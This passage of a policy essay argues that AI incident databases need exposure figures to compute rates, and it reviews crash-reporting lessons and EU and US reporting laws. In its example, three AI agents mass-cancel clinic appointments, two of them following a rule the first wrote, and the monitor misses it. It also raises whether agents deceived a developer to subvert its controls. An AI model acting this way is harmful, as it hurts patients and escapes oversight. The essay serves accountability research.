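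| Observed facts | The booking log shows 412 cancellations. The clinics restored 371 appointments within a week |
| People | 412 lost an appointment. Six had treatment delayed. Effect on the others unknown |
| Agents | Three, two of which followed a rule written by the first |
| System | Version 4.2, with a working limit of 200 cancellations per agent per day |
| Autonomy | Cancellations needed no approval. The clinics had changed this setting on 27 February |
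| Task | Routine clean-up, rated easy by a reviewer who saw only the request |
| Discovery | A receptionist complained. The monitor raised no alert |
| First judgment | Developer's support team, 9 April: user error. The team knew the version and the approval setting |
| Second judgment | Outside reviewer, 30 April: the agents contributed. The reviewer knew neither |

An engineer can see from the second entry that the limit applied to each agent separately. Three agents could cancel 600 appointments a day without exceeding it, so the developer should set one limit for the whole group.

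### Exposure returns and uneventful use

Even a perfect entry can't show how often such incidents happen. To work that out, each operator would file an *exposure return*, a quarterly statement of how much people used the system, in a unit chosen to suit the harm. Operators would file one even in quarters without incidents, because otherwise nobody could tell whether an operator had no incidents or hadn't reported them.

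The clinics' developer might file these figures for all its customers.

| Version 4.2, first quarter | Approval required | No approval |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 900,000 | 100,000 |
| Share of tasks monitored | 95% | 60% |
| Incidents found in monitored tasks | 36 | 16 |

The developer found these incidents only in the tasks it monitored. Dividing by those tasks gives about 4.2 incidents per 100,000 with approval and 26.7 without, a ratio of 6.3. Dividing by all tasks gives 4 and 16, a ratio of 4, so a return that left out the monitoring row would make unsupervised agents look better than they are. The developer should also break the figures down by type of task, because the mix of tasks may differ with and without approval.

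The database also needs some control events, in which the system was present but not implicated. At the clinics, these might be bookings lost when the phone line failed. They belong in a separate file so that nobody counts them as AI failures. A random sample of ordinary tasks is useful too, and 1,000 tasks are enough to estimate the share of hard ones to within about 3 percentage points.

### Lessons from crash records and the AI Incident Database

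After sorting the federal crash reports by hand, Teoh and colleagues at IIHS recommended changes that would let a researcher download the file and get results immediately. They want regulators to mark the most complete report of each crash and give each crash its own identifier, separate from the company and vehicle identifiers. In spring 2023, for example, Cruise cars sideswiped other Cruise cars twice. Each was one crash involving two automated vehicles, much as the clinics had one incident involving three agents.

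Their other recommendations include:

- **Who or what was driving immediately before impact.** A driver may have switched the automation off during the 30 seconds that the current rule covers. The record should also distinguish a remote worker who steers the car from one who only advises it.
- **Standard codes for damage**, such as a dented panel or broken headlight, because "minor damage" can mean many things.
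- **The injury scale that police already use.** An AI database could similarly adopt the harm scale of whatever it will be compared with, such as a hospital's own scale for errors by staff.
- **Mileage by month and place**, split into supervised and driverless operation.
- **No complete redaction of narratives.**

The IIHS team welcomes the higher reporting threshold of June 2025, which should greatly reduce the number of trivial reports. But counts from before and after the change can't be compared directly. If the new threshold excluded half of the earlier crashes that the team judged too minor for people to report, the count would fall by 39% with no change in how the cars drive.

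A regulator can avoid this problem by collecting reports under both rules for a while, perhaps for a random tenth of minor crashes. Standard damage codes would also help, because analysts could use them to apply the new threshold to old crashes. Each record should include the version of the rules it was filed under.

The editors of the AI Incident Database have learned to plan for missing facts. Paeth and colleagues point out that even companies may lack them, because customers modify a system or someone destroys its logs. A mandatory database will therefore have gaps too, and its forms should distinguish "unknown" from "no". One set of labels used with the database describes the technical causes of failures and marks each cause as "known" or "potential". It also includes the passage behind each label and the annotator's reasons, so a later editor can change "potential" to "known" if new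 evidence confirms the cause.

A long-running incident may need several entries in the version field, because the developer can update the system while the harm continues. Harm to society may not fit the "people" field. Paeth and colleagues give the example of YouTube's recommendations, which allegedly showed more election-fraud content to the users who most doubted the election. It is unclear whether this harmed any individual viewer. Entering "one incident, victims unknown" is honest, but a survey of viewers would measure the effect better.

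### What the law requires in December 2026

Current reporting laws serve purposes other than estimating rates. Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 30* (2025) lists the European Commission's aims for the main European reporting duty as early warning, accountability, timely correction and public trust. None of the laws below requires regular reports of exposure.

| Rule | Who reports | Deadline | Status in December 2026 |
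|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk systems | 15 days, or less for the gravest cases | Formally applies, but most high-risk rules do not yet |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk | Without undue delay | Applies |
| California, SB 53 | Developers of frontier models | 15 days | In force |
| New York, RAISE Act | Developers of frontier models | 72 hours | Starts 1 January 2027 |
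| OECD common reporting framework | Anyone who adopts it | None | Voluntary |

Article 73 of the EU AI Act requires a provider to report a serious incident once it has established a causal link between the incident and its system, or a reasonable likelihood of one. The provider normally has at most 15 days after learning of the incident, but only 10 for a death and 2 for a widespread infringement or serious disruption of critical infrastructure. It may send an incomplete report first. It must tell the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect a later investigation of the causes, which protects the evidence for the database's version and safeguard fields.

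Under the causal test, a provider must judge fault before deciding whether to report an event. A provider that sincerely attributes an event to user error may never report it, so the database will contain almost no events in which the system was blameless.

Article 73 applies from 2 August 2026. The European Union's amending regulation, in force since 27 July 2026, does not list it among the postponed provisions, but does postpone the rules that determine which systems are high-risk. Those rules now apply from 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Until those rules apply, it is doubtful that Article 73 obliges many providers to report anything. The Commission's guidance on reporting under Article 73 is also still a draft, according to Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank.

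Even after those dates, the Act will cover high-risk systems already on the market only if their design changes significantly, although public authorities' systems must comply by August 2030. Anyone who calculates a European rate will have to leave use of the exempt older systems out of the denominator as well.

The duties on general-purpose models, including reporting, stayed on their original timetable, as the National Law Review notes. The Act also requires providers to monitor their systems after release, but Mengesha and colleagues found that it doesn't specify how to analyse the data. The Commission must publish a template for the monitoring plans of high-risk systems by 2 September 2027, and could use it to ask for exposure figures without any new law.

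The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* is stricter about the timing of reports than about their content. A report must give the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a short plain description, and whether the event involved internal use of the model. It doesn't have to include the model's version, its safeguards or the number of people harmed. State officials will publish anonymised totals every year from 2028, but the reports are exempt from public-records requests.

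A qualifying event must also be extreme. Loss of control counts only if it causes death or injury, and the catastrophic-harm category requires more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face is not known to have injured anyone. It would probably qualify only if the agents had deceived their developer to subvert its controls in a way that showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe, and lawyers could dispute whether they did.

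Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) describes the New York regulator's rulemaking powers as broad. The regulator also decides what goes in the disclosure statement that large developers must file, so it could ask for usage figures. But developers normally renew the statement only every two years, which is too seldom to track a fast-growing product.

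The OECD framework is a common template for describing incidents, and the European Commission (2025) says it wants European reporting to align with the framework where possible. A shared template makes incident counts easier to compare, but people fill it in only when something has gone wrong, so it can't supply the exposure data needed to calculate rates.

### Liability, secrecy and privacy

Companies have a good reason not to write any of this down. In March 2026 a jury found Meta and Google liable in a trial over social media addiction, and about two thousand similar lawsuits were pending. McGregor (2026), in *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem*, argues that a plaintiff's lawyer would like to find a frank internal account of what went wrong. He advises companies to collect incidents internally and have their lawyers turn them into engineering requirements without adding to the company's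 liability.

That may make one company's product safer, but competitors and the public learn nothing from it. Separating facts from judgments would help a little, since a log entry is less damaging than an engineer's admission of fault. The log entry would still be evidence, though. An exemption from public-records requests doesn't by itself keep a document out of a lawsuit. Legislators who want candid reports will probably have to limit how courts can use them, which could make it harder for victims to prove their case.

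McGregor also tells corporate lawyers that incident reporting is the best way to support the claim that their technology is getting safer, but it can do so only alongside exposure data. Without usage figures, a company whose product is spreading fast cannot rebut a headline about rising incidents.

McGregor recommends that governments start with security incidents, because officials already know how to collect them and companies object less. He sees H.R. 9333, a bill introduced in Congress in June 2026, as a possible path from there to wider federal reporting. This is politically sensible, but security incidents are the hardest to turn into rates, since nobody knows how many attacks fail. In his workshop talk a month earlier, McGregor suggested that governments have their own interest in recording AI failures because they use AI extensively themselves. That approach suits rates better, because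 an agency could log its own tasks along with its own incidents, without asking any company for permission.

Commercial secrecy is a weaker objection than liability. A rival might learn something from exact usage figures, but an analyst rarely needs them. If a company has 20 incidents, the 95% interval for the expected number runs from about 12 to 31 because of chance alone. Rounding the exposure to the nearest 10% changes the rate by about 5% at most, which is small by comparison. The regulator can keep the exact figure and publish the rounded one.

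Exposure returns contain only totals, so they pose little threat to users' privacy unless a category is tiny. If only one hospital in a region uses a product, a regional figure reveals that hospital's activity, so the regulator should merge that figure with others. Incident narratives are far more sensitive, particularly when they describe a suicidal teenager. Approved researchers could read them under confidentiality rules while the public sees only the coded fields.

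### Cost and gaming

Small businesses don't need to arrange blind reviews of every failed task, because reviewers can judge a random sample and regulators can exempt small operators. Exposure should be easy to report for companies that charge by usage, since they already count it for their bills. If companies don't enter the facts of each incident in a form, recovering them later takes a lot of work. The IIHS team had to read hundreds of narratives to do it.

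Gaming is harder to prevent. A company judged by its rate can pad the denominator with trivial tasks, call its failures user error, or look for them less carefully. A regulator can fix the unit in advance, check the company's reports against billing records, and plant test events to see how many the company's monitor catches. These measures won't stop a determined cheat, but they make cheating riskier than it is with today's voluntary figures.

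The law should penalize companies that hide incidents, not those with high incident rates, because fining high rates rewards poor monitoring. New York's law follows this approach. It allows a penalty of up to $1 million for a first failure to report and up to $3 million for later ones, and sets no penalty for the number of incidents reported.

### Single cases and rates

The most fundamental objection is that incident databases don't need rates. McGregor founded the AI Incident Database so that companies would stop repeating one another's mistakes. He modeled it on aviation, where people report failures because they expect reporting to prevent a recurrence rather than get them punished. An investigator who finds a cracked part after a crash doesn't need to know how many flights landed safely. Publishing rates might even do harm if companies respond by reporting less.

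This is a good argument for collecting detailed cases, and for keeping the people who investigate them separate from the people who impose penalties. It doesn't show that rates are unnecessary. Aviation's best evidence that its investigations work is a rate, the fall in deaths per passenger mile. Engineers can learn from a case what to fix, but they need rates to find out whether the fix worked and which known problems harm the most people.

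Sometimes a single event justifies action without exposure data, most clearly when the harm is serious and has a known cause that every copy of the system shares. In 2023, a Cruise car collided with a pedestrian and then dragged her while trying to pull over. Other Cruise cars ran the same software and could have done the same, so there was no reason to wait for a second injury before changing it.

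A single failure can also be strong evidence against a claim that failures are very rare. Suppose a company says that its safeguard fails no more than once in a billion tasks, but the safeguard fails within roughly the first 10 million. If the claim were true, the chance of any failure by then would be at most about 1%. A rough estimate of exposure is enough here, because the chance would be at most 0.5% with 5 million tasks and 2% with 20 million, and a regulator could reasonably demand an investigation in either case.

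A single event can't show that a whole technology is too dangerous. Teoh and colleagues note that Cruise's crash and the 2018 crash in which an Uber test car killed a pedestrian were enough to shut down both companies' driverless programmes, though such high-profile crashes may not represent how driverless cars perform in general. Each crash was a strong reason to stop that company's cars and find the fault, but neither could show whether driverless cars kill more or fewer people per mile than human drivers do.
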